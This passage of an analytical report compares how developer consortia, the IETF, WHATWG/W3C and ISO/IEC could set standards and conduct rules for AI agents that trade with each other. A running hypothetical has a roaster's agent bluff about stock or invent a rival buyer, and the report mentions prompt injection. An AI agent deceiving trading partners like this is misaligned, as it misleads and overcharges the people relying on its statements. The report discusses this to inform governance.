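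The foundation also says that A2A is in production use in supply chains and finance, but firms told Reid and colleagues in mid-2026 that hardly anyone was deliberately connecting agents to one another. The foundation has an interest in making adoption look good. Its most detailed example is a phone system on which Huawei's assistant passes tasks to agents inside apps, where the platform's owner can set terms for everyone.

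### Who decides a change to MCP

Under the governance rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a group of core maintainers meets every two weeks and decides the protocol's text. Paying the foundation does not buy a vote. Two lead maintainers can veto any of the group's decisions, and they appoint and remove its members. Only the leads can propose a change to the governance rules, which a Linux Foundation company and two thirds of the core maintainers must then approve.

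Maintainers hold their posts as individuals, and no company has a reserved place, but some maintainers work for AI developers. David Soria Parra, one of the leads, works for Anthropic, where MCP began, and Nick Cooper of OpenAI is both a core maintainer and a member of the foundation's governing board. Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced this arrangement in July 2025, as part of a formal governance model with a procedure for proposals, more than four months before the foundation existed.

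Suppose a software firm wants every stock lookup to return a signed time stamp, so that the roaster can later prove what information its agent had when it made a promise. The Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* require the firm to take the idea to the working group for that area, which must agree to sponsor it. A proposal without a sponsor after 180 days becomes dormant. The firm must then build a working prototype, and the core maintainers accept the proposal, reject it or send it back. Before an accepted proposal becomes final, the firm must write the specification text and complete a working implementation, and someone must supply a test that this implementation passes.

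That last requirement would cause trouble for rules about agents' behaviour. Anyone who proposes a change to what programs visibly do must match each "must" and "should" in it to a test or a documented reason for having none. A test program can check that a time stamp is present and a signature is valid, but it cannot check a rule against bluffing about stock. The maintainers could accept such a rule with a documented exclusion, but the specification would then contain a rule that no test enforces.

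### One change, from draft to release

The removal of sessions from MCP shows how quickly its maintainers can work. The version of 25 November 2025 still allowed sessions. Six proposals together removed them. One of these, SEP-2567 (Vaswani, *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, 2026), covers the handles that servers now issue instead. The maintainers published a release candidate on 21 May 2026 and the final text on 28 July (PPC Land, *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear*, 2026). Support began to reach Claude on the day of release, as Anthropic announced in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

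Eight months separate the two versions, though some of the design work may well have begun before November. The last stage, from candidate to final text, took 68 days, even though this was the largest revision since MCP's launch. A company with its own staff among the maintainers was the first to adopt the final text, almost immediately, but operators who had built their servers around sessions, including those in advertising technology, had to rebuild them.

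The Agentic AI Foundation notes that MCP formerly had no policy on removing features, so a breaking change could come without warning. To slow future revisions, MCP now requires at least twelve months between announcing that a feature will be removed and removing it. This delay is reasonable for a message format because it provides stability, but a rule of conduct might need to be fixed faster, for instance if it turned out to help the agents of rival roasters keep prices high.

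### Should developers write the rules of conduct?

The argument for leaving behaviour to the developers has three premises:

1. Developers know how their agents work better than anyone else does.
2. They control the models and the software in which any rule has to take effect.
3. They can act at once, while public bodies are still deliberating.

If all this is true, the argument goes, developers are the natural authors of rules on how agents should treat one another.

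The first premise holds for the models themselves but is much weaker for interactions between them. In its reply to the US government, the Forum said that agents are hard to evaluate and that prompt injection, the hijacking of an agent by hidden instructions, is an unsolved problem. It listed interaction between agents as a topic for study. Shi and colleagues found that the same model could act as it had said it would in one game and not in another, which its developer would not have learned by testing the model in isolation. Developers also have no special knowledge of the trades in which agents will work. People who buy and sell coffee, for example, should decide whether a late delivery excuses the buyer. The Agentic AI Foundation has more of this knowledge than the Forum because banks and payment companies have joined it, but most of them are customers for agents, not the people on whom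 agents will be used.

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests and can change its products in a day. But the roaster writes its agent's instructions, and may falsely tell an honest model that the warehouse is full. The Forum's brief divides responsibility for security among developers, deployers, suppliers of tools, outside services and users. The roaster can also choose a model whose weights are public and have someone retrain it. Each consortium also lacks some developers. All six members of the Forum have their headquarters in the United States. The foundation has a wider membership, including Mistral from France and the two Chinese companies, but its announcements up to August 2026 do not name Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. A promise among members does not bind developers outside the group, and a member whose agents keep the promise may lose business to them.

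How quickly developers can agree depends on what they are agreeing on. The Forum received its mandate to share information in July 2023 and announced the agreement 20 months later, although only a few companies had to sign and the text covers a narrow set of risks. Lawyers had to settle its scope, protect trade secrets and make sure that rivals could lawfully exchange information. MCP's maintainers took less than ten months between two versions of a far more complicated text. The comparison is rough, since the legal questions differ, but it suggests that developers can agree on a technical format faster than on commitments they must keep.

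Another problem with the argument is that developers' knowledge, control and speed enable them to write rules but give them no reason to write rules that protect other people. A company that sells agents to roasters will not be eager to forbid those agents from following a rival's price rise, however well it understands how they do it. Developers have to take part in setting standards, because a rule they cannot build into an agent is useless, but this does not justify a committee made up only of developers.

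### What either body could enforce

If its members agreed, the Forum could write a behavioural commitment, such as a condition of entry requiring members' agents to distinguish binding promises from statements of intent and not to knowingly deceive other agents. The safety fund could pay for tests, and six companies are few enough to negotiate together. The commitment would be harder to enforce. The board consists of members' employees, so each company would be judging competitors that could later judge it. The agreement on information sharing is voluntary, and there is no published scale of penalties for breaking the conditions of membership. Expulsion is the obvious sanction, but it would cut the offender off from warnings about attacks on its models, leaving the other members with a less secure company in their market. Only a very serious breach would make that worthwhile.

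Expelling a member from the foundation would not take any agents off the network, because anyone may use MCP under its open licence. The foundation could instead withhold a mark of approval. It already mentions conformance programmes among the benefits of Gold membership, and buyers might insist on such a mark. But a mark based on tests of message traffic would show only that an agent uses MCP correctly, which a fraudulent agent can also do.

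The foundation is much better placed than the Forum to set formats that support promises. OpenAI and Anthropic combined their work there on MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools display forms and charts inside a conversation. It appeared on 26 January 2026, seven weeks after the foundation's launch, and ChatGPT and Claude both adopted it. Nalley credits the foundation's neutral governance, though the companies also had a commercial reason to avoid duplicating work. One working group's remit includes "handoff protocols, role definitions, and state guarantees", which cover how agents pass work to each other and what each can rely on afterwards. This is the closest the foundation has come to addressing agents' conduct, and a shared record of commitments would fit within that remit.

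Someone else would have to make such a record binding. Payment companies could do so for purchases, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for sign-in standards, has begun work on payments by agents. The café chain could also do it alone, by requiring in its supply contract that the roaster's agent use the record and that the roaster be responsible for the record's contents. If 12 bags then arrived instead of 18, the chain would take its copy to a court or an arbitrator, and neither consortium would have to decide the dispute.

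## Open internet standards processes

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has no formal membership, so no one can buy a seat. Engineers take part as individuals, and anyone can join a mailing list and object to a proposal. The IETF maintains several of the standards that MCP and A2A already depend on, including HTTP, which carries web traffic, and OAuth, which lets a person give a program limited access to an account. Since 2025, some of its participants have wanted it to standardise communication between agents.

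### How a proposal becomes an internet standard

An engineer who wants a standard way to record what agents have promised one another can start by posting an internet-draft, which anyone may do. The draft expires after at most six months unless she updates it, and the IETF (2026) asks in its standard notice that people cite drafts only as work in progress. She can also book a room for a side meeting at one of the IETF's three annual meetings, although side meetings have no formal standing.

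If enough people are interested, she can request a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session, an exploratory meeting on the official agenda. Wood (2026), in *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna*, explains that BoFs that aim to create a working group have to confirm consensus, energy and a tight enough scope. The working group also needs a charter, a short text that sets its tasks and limits. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), whose members oversee the IETF's subject areas, decides whether to approve the charter.

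The group's chairs look for rough consensus. The group must answer every objection, but it can go ahead even if the objector dislikes the answer. The chairs don't decide by counting votes, so one engineer who finds a real flaw can hold up a draft that a hundred others like. Apparent agreement at a meeting still needs confirmation on the mailing list. Participants also give weight to running code, meaning programs that show a draft works. The IETF (2026) holds a free hackathon for writing such code on the weekend before its November meeting.

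Once the group is satisfied, the whole IETF can comment one last time and the IESG reviews the text. The IETF then publishes it as a numbered document called an RFC, which anyone can read for free. A participant who thinks the group ignored an objection can appeal to the IESG and then to the Internet Architecture Board, a separate committee. MCP has no such appeals process, since its two lead maintainers can veto any decision.

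### From side meetings to a draft charter

Work on agents began in side meetings in 2025. About 125 people attended one in Montreal that November and roughly as many joined online, according to *Agentic AI communications* (2026), an IETF blog post by one of the organisers. He saw little need to standardise how people talk to their own agents, but considered messages between agents different because they often cross between organisations. For example, an agent that books a table through a restaurant's agent needs its user's credentials, and the user may want to limit what else it reveals.

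Other groups of engineers had their own proposals, and their side meetings clashed with the regular agenda. The IETF therefore scheduled a two-hour coordination session in Shenzhen for 18 March 2026 (Internet Society, *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*, 2026). *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (CATALIST)* (Farrel, 2026), the request for the session, lists seven candidate efforts for six ten-minute slots and rules out using the session to choose between them. It also sets aside time for work at the W3C, the Linux Foundation and two telecommunications bodies.

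One effort, later called agentproto, planned to seek a working group at the July meeting in Vienna. In January, Raggett (2026) described its plans for an informational document on the overall framework, a standard for sessions between agents, and a protocol through which agents would collaborate on tasks. The July charter dropped the collaboration protocol, which would have overlapped most with A2A. It kept the session standard, made the framework a standard rather than an informational document, and added a study of use cases and gaps.

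A session here is a lasting connection that keeps track of a shared task. The proponents gave the example of a traveller who tells an agent to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. The cancellation must reach the right agents, perhaps through several companies, and stop any related file transfers without disturbing the rest of the trip. HTTP treats each request separately, so it does not do this by itself.

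The request for the Vienna session (Krishnan, 2026, *Agent Communication Protocols*) lists nine proponents. Three work for Huawei, two for Cisco, and one each for Alibaba, Nokia and China Mobile; the records give no employer for the ninth. Most of these companies build or run networks. No proponent is listed as working for Anthropic, where MCP began, or Google, where A2A began.

### The vote in Vienna

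The IETF recorded 368 attendees at the session on 23 July 2026. The chairs asked for a show of hands on eight questions. The results below come from the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026).

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
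| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The polls are not binding. The minutes are a draft that one of the chairs compiled with an AI tool from notes, chat and slides, so the speakers' names and affiliations are provisional.

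If roughly the same 210 people answered the questions on scope and on forming a group, at least 68 of them supported a charter based on a draft whose scope they thought was wrong. They may have expected to fix it later. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the presenters, also warned against confusing "correct" with "complete", since some people may have voted no because they wanted more in the charter.

The last row is the least encouraging for the proponents, as only 42 people, about one in nine of those attending, said they would build the protocols, although 137 were willing to write or review drafts. The lower figure may understate interest, because the chairs added the question about building during the session and many engineers can't commit their employers on the spot. Still, a session protocol that few companies implement would not help agents from different developers understand each other.

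*IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* (Hayes, 2026) reported that the group "was chartered with strong consensus", but a BoF cannot charter a group, and the same article noted that participants had rejected the initial scope by 124 to 38. The next steps agreed in Vienna were to create a new mailing list, revise the scope and check the consensus online. The IETF's following meeting was due in San Francisco in November 2026, and it is unclear whether the IESG has approved a charter since Vienna.

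### Why users of MCP and A2A would move

Santosh Pallagatti asked the Vienna meeting why the communities around MCP and A2A would rebuild on a new IETF layer when both already handle sessions and context at scale. Parisa Foroughi added that A2A already has a context ID that agents share when they work toward the same goal. In the meeting's chat, Maxwell Gerber mentioned that MCP was removing its protocol sessions. The version that removed them came out five days later.

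The proponents replied that existing protocols leave gaps. An internet-draft of June 2026, which the IETF (2026) lists as work in progress, says that MCP and A2A do not define how agents find each other across organisations, how to verify a chain of delegated authority or how to keep a session going. Jonathan Rosenberg, another proponent, argued that MCP's trouble with sessions showed the need for a new protocol. Suhas Nandakumar pointed to the work of connecting dozens of agent frameworks, each with its own way of carrying messages. If every pair needs its own translator, 24 frameworks need 276 translators. With a common layer, each framework needs only one connection.

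That calculation supports a common layer, but not necessarily a new one. If most agents already use A2A, making A2A the common layer would take the least work. Brian Trammell suggested that the IETF just define what a context ID means and let A2A and other protocols adopt the definition. Ted Hardie likewise wanted the charter to concentrate on passing context between organisations, partly so that MCP and A2A developers would not see it as a replacement for their work. A narrower standard like this seems more likely to succeed than a full session protocol, because developers whose software already works would have to change much less.

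The IETF would still need those developers' cooperation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project assigns session mechanics to one of its own working groups, and the IETF's chairs acknowledged that they could coordinate with such projects but not direct them. A participant from MCP had proposed a change to the charter, which suggested some goodwill. Stephen Farrell preferred to wait until others had shown that agents could pass authorisation along safely, and then fill any remaining gaps.

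### Behaviour outside the charter

The draft charter in the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026) excludes standards for agents' behaviour, decision-making and planning. It also excludes "AI agent behavioral security", such as preventing a model from making things up, but allows protocols that ask a user to confirm an action. Under this charter, the IETF could therefore standardise the message that asks the café chain's manager to approve an order for 18 bags, but could not forbid the roaster's agent from bluffing about its stock.

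Altanai Bisht objected to excluding behavioural security altogether. She wanted a protocol to carry audit signals that would help applications detect misuse, though she did not expect it to solve deepfakes. Her request fits the IETF's usual work better than the charter's wording suggests, because checking that an audit signal is present and correctly signed is a matter of message format, even if somebody else has to decide what counts as misuse.

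Other speakers asked who would answer for an agent's actions. Naveed Ihsanullah noted that sessions end and credentials expire, so auditors may find a record of what an agent did without finding its owner. He asked whether the planned study of gaps would count lasting ownership as a gap. Thomas Hardjono asked whether the framework would cover ownership for the purpose of legal liability, and said the American Bar Association was interested. Suresh Krishnan expected the group that maintains OAuth to handle what an agent may do, but permission to place an order does not determine who must pay if the order goes wrong.

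The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, had already taken up agent behaviour directly. Earlier in July 2026, it launched a focus group on identity and trust for AI agents, whose planned outputs include benchmarks for assessing agents continuously, according to IT-Online's *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity* (2026). The focus group reports to the ITU's security standards group, whose chair, Arnaud Taddei, also spoke in Vienna. He opposed the IETF's framework and asked the meeting to draw on ITU work instead of redefining identity. He may well be right about duplication, but he also leads a body with a competing claim to the subject.

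### Discovery, secured collaboration and the W3C

The agentproto charter left discovery, the problem of finding an agent with the right skills, to a separate effort called DAWN. Forkast describes a plan to build discovery on the domain name system, which already translates website names into network addresses. It also reports that DAWN was deferred and that the IESG had declined an earlier request on discovery. Forkast wrongly announced agentproto's charter, so these details need some caution. A third effort, DMSC, concerns secure collaboration among several agents, and its Vienna session was not intended to form a group.

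Dividing the work keeps each group's task manageable, but the café chain needs all the parts because its agent has to find the roaster, check its identity, exchange messages and withdraw permission if something goes wrong. A delay in one group can hold up the others or lead them to make incompatible assumptions.

Unlike the IETF, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for web pages and browsers, has member organisations that pay fees. These members review the charters of the working groups that write its formal standards. The W3C also hosts community groups, which need only five supporters to start and which anyone may join without paying. Their reports are not W3C standards. To become one, a report has to move to a working group and pass wide review, tests of whether people can implement it, and a review by the members. Even then, the W3C depends on companies to adopt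 the standard, as became clear when browser makers set up a rival body.

The W3C's AI Agent Protocol Community Group met in October and November 2025 (W3C, *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by thread*, 2025). That November, a participant sought one more supporter for another group, on the meaning of agents' messages. That subject includes the confusion between bags and crates, which the IETF's session protocol would not resolve. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less direct duplication between the two bodies than their similar labels suggest.

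### Why commercial stakes slow consensus

Timothy Simcoe's economic study *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) examined a slowdown in the IETF's production of standards between 1993 and 2003. Simcoe linked the slowdown to the rapid commercialisation of the internet, which created conflicts over who would gain from each standard. Engineers can often settle a disagreement about the best design with a test, but a test does not help much when a company already sells products built on the losing design.

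An example with illustrative numbers shows how this causes delay. Suppose a company gains 3 if a working group adopts its design and 1 if the group adopts a rival's, and waiting for another meeting reduces its gain by 0.2. If the company gives way now, it gets 1. If it holds out for one more meeting, it gets 2.8 if the rival gives way and 0.8 if it has to give way itself. If the probability that the rival gives way is *p*, holding out is worth 0.8 + 2*p* on average, which is more than 1 whenever *p* is above one tenth. The rival can reason the same way, so both may wait through several meetings.

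Now suppose the company gains 2.1 from its own design and 1.9 from the rival's. Holding out is worth 1.7 + 0.2*p*, which is never more than the 1.9 it would get by giving way at once. The loss from delay is the same in both cases, but the company now has much less to gain from getting its own design adopted. This favours standardising agent formats before companies have built large businesses on them, and it may already be late for the parts that MCP and A2A cover.

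Procedure only partly explains the IETF's pace. Krishnan requested the Vienna session on 17 May 2026 and got approval on 11 June, and the session took place six weeks later. But a year had passed since the first side meetings on agents, and participants still disagreed about what the group should do.

Companies that control both an agent and the places where it trades can move much faster. In October 2026, The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* reported that Meta and Sierra, which makes customer service agents, planned to publish version 0.1 of a protocol for agents that deal with businesses. A blog post by the software vendor Fullstory, *Agent Identification Is a Stopgap. Agent Experience Is the Work*, says version 1.0 came out on 13 November. It also says Meta had turned the protocol on for every user of its Muse agent, and Shopify for every merchant on its platform. The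 protocol's partners thus had a first version and many users within weeks, without having to answer objections from everyone the protocol would affect.

### What openness can justify

The argument for the IETF's legitimacy is that anyone may join its discussions, its records are public, and its groups must answer objections no matter who raises them. Participants who know that a patent they or their employer owns covers their contribution must also disclose it or stay out of the discussion. This makes it harder for a company to steer a group toward a design it has patented and then demand payment. Outsiders can read who objected in Vienna and why, but they cannot read the exchanges between members of the Frontier Model Forum.

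Taking part is still expensive. The IETF does most of its work online and offers waivers of its meeting fees, but its meetings move between continents, with Kuala Lumpur, Berlin and Vancouver to follow San Francisco. A larger burden than travel is the time a skilled person needs to follow a technical argument over months or years. The café chain is unlikely to send anyone, and its customers are even less likely to attend. Because people participate as individuals, a company can't cast a block vote, but it can pay more people to write drafts and answer objections. Three of the nine proponents of agentproto were Huawei employees.

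The IETF also cannot make anyone follow its standards. Another of its groups is developing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may train on their work. Flanagan notes that the group does not try to enforce those preferences or determine whether an AI system has respected them. The lack of enforcement matters little for message formats, but it matters more for promises, because the roaster can follow every RFC and still gain by breaking its promise.

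More enforcement power alone would not make the IETF suited to writing rules on promises. Its participants can judge whether a signature is secure or a cancellation reaches the right agent. But a rule on whether a buyer may abandon a deal when a cheaper offer appears is a matter of fairness between traders. The café chain can comment on such a rule through an open mailing list, but that openness does not give the engineers who happen to be on the list a mandate to decide it.

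## How browser makers set up a rival to the W3C

In 2004, the makers of three web browsers disagreed with the W3C about the future of HTML, the language of web pages, and began writing the standard themselves. Fifteen years later, the W3C agreed to stop publishing its own version. A body that set message formats for AI agents against the wishes of the companies that build them could lose control of those formats in the same way. The comparison is weaker for rules about how agents behave.

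### The vote in San Jose

On 1 and 2 June 2004, about 60 people met in San Jose for a W3C workshop on web applications, which are programs that run inside web pages. Opera and Mozilla, both browser makers, had submitted a joint paper. In its opening lines, which SitePoint quoted, they warned that individual companies might fill the need for such applications before a shared specification existed. They wanted to extend HTML step by step so that existing pages would keep working.

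Bicking's *Is W3C a loving mother?* quotes an account of the workshop by Ian Hickson, who worked for Opera. In it, Steven Pemberton pointed out that the W3C had decided six years earlier that HTML was dead and that a set of new languages would replace it. These included XHTML 2, a stricter successor to HTML that dropped many of its existing features.

Hickson asked the workshop whether the W3C should extend HTML, the styling language CSS, and the DOM, the interface scripts use to read and change a page. According to W3C (2004), eight people voted yes and 11 no. Without the DOM in the question, eight voted yes and 14 no. A plan to combine the W3C's newer formats for mobile devices passed 19 to zero. The polls were not binding, but the W3C said it did not intend to put resources into extending HTML beyond its existing groups' work.

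An archived W3C wiki page, *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions*, records Hickson's view that all the browser makers present favoured some version of the proposal, but that the other members easily outnumbered them. The opposition therefore came from organisations that would not have to build the proposal into a browser.

Two days after the workshop, Hickson announced the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG), whose founders came from Apple, Mozilla and Opera. According to WHATWG's *WHAT open mailing list announcement* (2004), the participants had already worked on specifications by private email for several months, so the browser makers were coordinating before they lost the vote. They still planned to submit their results to a standards organisation. Anyone could join the mailing list and debate how to extend HTML, but Hickson told a critic that July that the group's basic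 mission of extending it was not up for discussion.

### Two versions of HTML

No major browser adopted XHTML 2. In 2007 the W3C started a new HTML group, which took WHATWG's draft as its starting point. The W3C let the XHTML 2 group's charter expire at the end of 2009.

The two bodies then disagreed about when a standard is finished. WHATWG decided to drop version numbers and make HTML a "living standard", which its editors revise continuously. A writer in Computerworld objected that developers could no longer specify which version of HTML a project should follow, and that the rules might change before the project was finished. The W3C continued to publish numbered versions, and from 2012 each body maintained its own text of the standard.

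In September 2014, Anne van Kesteren, a WHATWG editor, complained on a Mozilla mailing list that the W3C had published a copy 500 changes behind the original (van Kesteren and Dubost, 2014). Karl Dubost answered as part of "the W3C crowd" and pointed out that Mozilla had a conflict because it took part in both bodies.

In *Further working mode changes*, a post from December 2017, WHATWG acknowledged that it had only partly met its goals without all the makers of browser engines taking part. An engine is the part of a browser that turns a page's code into what the user sees. WHATWG also lacked the patent policy expected of a standards organisation. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla now gave it one, under which contributors license relevant patents free of charge, and formed a steering group to govern WHATWG.

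In April 2018, the four companies all opposed the W3C's plan to approve version 4.1 of its DOM standard. *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards* (Cimpanu, 2019) reports that the standard did not go forward and browsers did not implement it, even though the W3C had hundreds of other members.

The two bodies signed an agreement on 28 May 2019 (W3C, 2019). Under it, WHATWG develops HTML and the DOM, and the W3C gave up its plans for HTML 5.3 and DOM 4.1. The W3C can comment on WHATWG's snapshots and endorse them as its own standards. If it objects, the dispute goes to WHATWG's steering group, then to the W3C's technical advisers, and then to the W3C's director. The W3C can also refuse to endorse a snapshot. As a last resort, it can publish a different version, but WHATWG may then end the agreement. Most of the terms are not legally binding, and either side can leave with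 nine months' notice.

The W3C's endorsement took time. Its *Call for Review* shows that it was still inviting comments on the DOM snapshot of 18 June 2019 a year after that date. WHATWG's editors could change the living standard without waiting for the outcome.

### Why the browser makers could leave

A web standard has no effect until someone builds it into a browser. Suppose, for illustration, that a new kind of form costs an online shop 2 to add and is worth 10 if every visitor can use it. The shop should add the form once browsers used by more than 20% of its visitors support it. If no browser supports the form, the shop gains nothing from it, however many W3C members voted for it.

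The same calculation limited the browser makers. Microsoft's Internet Explorer was by far the most widely used browser in 2004, and Microsoft was not a founder of WHATWG. Brendan Eich, who worked on Mozilla, wrote in *The non-world non-wide non-web* that web authors care about browsers' market share. He wanted to improve HTML gradually and provide extra code that would make new features work in Internet Explorer. A shop could then adopt a feature without losing visitors whose browsers lacked it.

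The W3C depended on browser makers to implement its standards, but they could build features without its approval. Companies can therefore leave a standards body if they control the products that implement its standards and can coordinate without it. For a rival standard to succeed, they also need enough users between them or a way to make the standard easy for everyone else to follow.

### How WHATWG decides

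If the shop wants browsers to support a new form field, it can propose the change to WHATWG without paying a membership fee. Under WHATWG's Working Mode, its guide to daily procedure, at least two implementers must support any addition, but they don't have to build it. The change should come with tests, and someone must file a bug report for every browser that fails them. The shop would also be asked, on the form for changing HTML, to confirm that no implementer is opposed.

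Under WHATWG's *Workstream Policy*, each standard has an editor, and only the editor and any deputies can change the text. If the editor judges that more than one browser maker will build a feature, the editor can add it without waiting for a numbered version. Editors publish a snapshot of the standard about every six months, mainly so that participants can check it against their patents.

A participant who disagrees with the editor can appeal to the steering group, which has the final say. WHATWG's *Steering Group Agreement* (2017) limits membership of the group to organisations that develop a core browser engine and distribute it widely. All existing members must agree to admit a new one. The group's decisions do not force a company to change its browser. The Working Mode acknowledges that implementers can always override an editor by building something else.

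These rules partly grew out of failures. WHATWG's *Improving interoperability* (2017) describes two table-related interfaces that browser makers ignored for ten years. WHATWG removed them from the standard, then found that WebKit, Apple's engine, had just added them. Van Kesteren (2017) recalls in *Testing standards* that the early assumption was that a sufficiently detailed standard would lead to compatible browsers. Van Kesteren's post *Working mode* describes the requirements for tests and implementers' support as the biggest change since 2004.

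### A rescue or a transfer of control

Supporters think the episode rescued a useful standard. Eich argued in 2004 that a new web built on XHTML and related languages was a dream that would never come true. In *Ten years of WHATWG*, Lawson (2014) called the group's achievements remarkable. The failure of XHTML 2 supports Eich's prediction, but the browser makers helped cause that failure by refusing to implement the language.

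Cimpanu saw the 2019 agreement as a victory that gave the browser makers control of HTML and the DOM. When readers made similar criticisms, the W3C promised to keep an active role and to continue its work on accessibility, privacy and support for different languages. It also said it would not endorse a specification that its own community rejected, though such a refusal would not change WHATWG's text or anyone's browser.

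The W3C had little control over browsers to give away, so the rescue reading is more convincing on this point. But the agreement changed who settles disputes about the official text. Previously, a company that makes screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, could object as a W3C member before a new version of HTML became a standard. It can still object before the W3C endorses a snapshot, and it can comment at WHATWG for free, but four browser makers now make the final decisions on the living standard.

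The number of independent engines has also fallen. Microsoft's Edge now uses the same engine as Google's Chrome, and WHATWG's form for changes to HTML lists three browser engines, from Google, Mozilla and Apple. According to the UK government's *Appendix F Understanding the role of browser engines*, a major rebuild of Mozilla's engine did not reverse its loss of market share. A rule that requires support from two implementers protects users less when there are so few implementers.

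### From browsers to AI agents

The case for leaving agent standards to developers would depend on agents resembling browsers in three ways: a few companies would have to control the products in which a rule takes effect, outsiders would have to be able to test those products, and a company whose product broke the rule would have to suffer the consequences. Developers could then agree on rules and would have good reason to keep them without an outside authority.

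Developers have this kind of control over message formats. The companies behind MCP and A2A work together in the Agentic AI Foundation and can revise either format without approval from the IETF or the W3C. If a standards body published a competing format that they refused to build, it could be abandoned, as XHTML 2 was. But developers have less control over promises, because the roaster chooses its agent's model and writes the agent's instructions.

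Testing also works much better for formats. Anyone can load the same page in several browsers and compare the results. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla take part in a joint project that measures progress by such tests, and 9to5Mac's *Apple’s WebKit team outlines browser interoperability priorities for 2026* reports a large rise in the pass rate of Apple's Safari during 2025. A similar public test could check whether agents read a date or a signature correctly, but not whether a claim about stock was true. If browser makers ignored parts of a public text for ten years, developers could go much longer ignoring a rule that is hard to test.

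When a browser fails to display a page, its user may switch to another browser. This gives the browser's maker a reason to support existing pages, even if that means departing from the standard. In 2007, WHATWG changed its standard for how browsers should write out certain blocks of text. Firefox's engine adopted the change in 2016, but Mozilla then reversed it because it was incompatible with existing pages.

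With promises, this pressure could work against honesty, since honest roasters may lose orders to dishonest ones. If a dishonest roaster's agent invents a rival buyer to raise the price, the café chain pays more and can't detect the lie from the coffee it receives. The roaster profits, and the agent's developer may even win customers.

WHATWG's method would make this worse. Its editors have to keep the text in line with what browsers do, and may remove a feature when implementers lose interest. The group calls this the "don't write fiction" rule. It makes sense for a format, since a shop cannot use a feature that no browser supports. But a rule against bluffing is most useful where agents bluff, and an editor who followed WHATWG's method would have to remove the rule because agents were breaking it.

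WHATWG started within days of the vote and can revise its standards continuously, but it took 13 years to bring in all the major engine makers and 15 to agree on a single text with the W3C. Developers of agent formats could avoid some of that delay by agreeing on patents and shared tests at the start. A standards body could help more by reviewing a format that developers already maintain than by writing a competing one, if it joins early enough to change the text.

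Continuous revision works less well for commitments. If the meaning of "binding promise" changed between the order and the delivery, the chain and the roaster could each claim to have followed the standard. Their contract would have to name a dated version, much as the Computerworld writer wanted for web projects. WHATWG keeps permanent copies of old versions, but it discourages other standards bodies from referring to them because they usually contain errors since fixed. The chain and the roaster would need the old wording, including its errors, to decide what the roaster owed.

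## ISO, IEC and IEEE

A contract between the café chain and the roaster could name a dated edition of a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), so both firms would know which text applied. ISO covers most subjects, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical technology. The two have a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1. IEEE, a US-based association of engineers, publishes standards under its own rules.

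### Who votes

Each country has one member in ISO and one in IEC, usually its national standards body. Some of these bodies are government agencies and others are private associations. A country that joins a committee as a participating member, or P-member, must vote on its drafts, while an observing member, or O-member, may follow the work without having to vote. Experts write the drafts, but only countries vote. An AI developer that wants to change a draft therefore has to persuade the national committee that prepares its country's vote.

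A standard on agents' conduct would probably concern several committees, such as those for AI and for finance. According to JSA's *第96回TMB会合概要* (2026), a Japanese summary of an ISO management board meeting, ISO combines the P-members of all the committees involved, but a country on two committees still has one vote. Each country must also settle its internal disagreements and submit a single position.

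Individuals vote in some IEEE projects and organisations vote in others. When organisations vote, a large developer and a small software firm have one vote each, and no government or national body has to approve the result. IEEE normally requires at least 75% of the ballot group to vote, and at least 75% of the yes and no votes to be yes.

### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC share a rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives. Recent editions set out these stages:

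| Stage | What happens | Usual voting period | What approval takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members vote on starting a project | 12 weeks | Two thirds of the P-members voting, and in a large committee at least five that promise to take part |
| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | None | Agreement among the experts |
| Committee | Committee members comment on the draft | 8 weeks | Consensus, or two thirds of the P-members voting if there is doubt |
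| Enquiry | All national members may vote | 12 weeks | Two thirds of the P-members voting, with no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Members vote on the final text | 8 weeks | The same thresholds as at enquiry |

Members can skip the last vote if the enquiry leads to no technical changes. Abstentions and negative votes that give no technical reason do not count.

A draft can meet one of the two enquiry thresholds and fail the other. Suppose 30 P-members and 10 other countries vote. If 20 P-members approve and 10 object, the draft meets the first threshold. It meets the second only if all 10 other countries approve, because the 10 objections are already a quarter of the 40 votes, the most allowed.

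A project has 18, 24 or 36 months from approval to publication, and most of the new projects that ISO (2026) listed for August are on the 36-month track. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, took 38 months. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the AI committee set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019 and approved the project plan in October 2020. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023, 50 months after the advisory group began.

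Other projects have fallen further behind schedule. ISO/IEC (2023) registered ISO/IEC 42102, a classification of AI methods, in August 2023. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) then supported a nine-month extension that moved publication to 30 April 2027, over an objection from the United Kingdom. The standard would then take 44 months, even though it only classifies AI and does not have to settle how AI should behave.

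### SC 42 and its plans for agents

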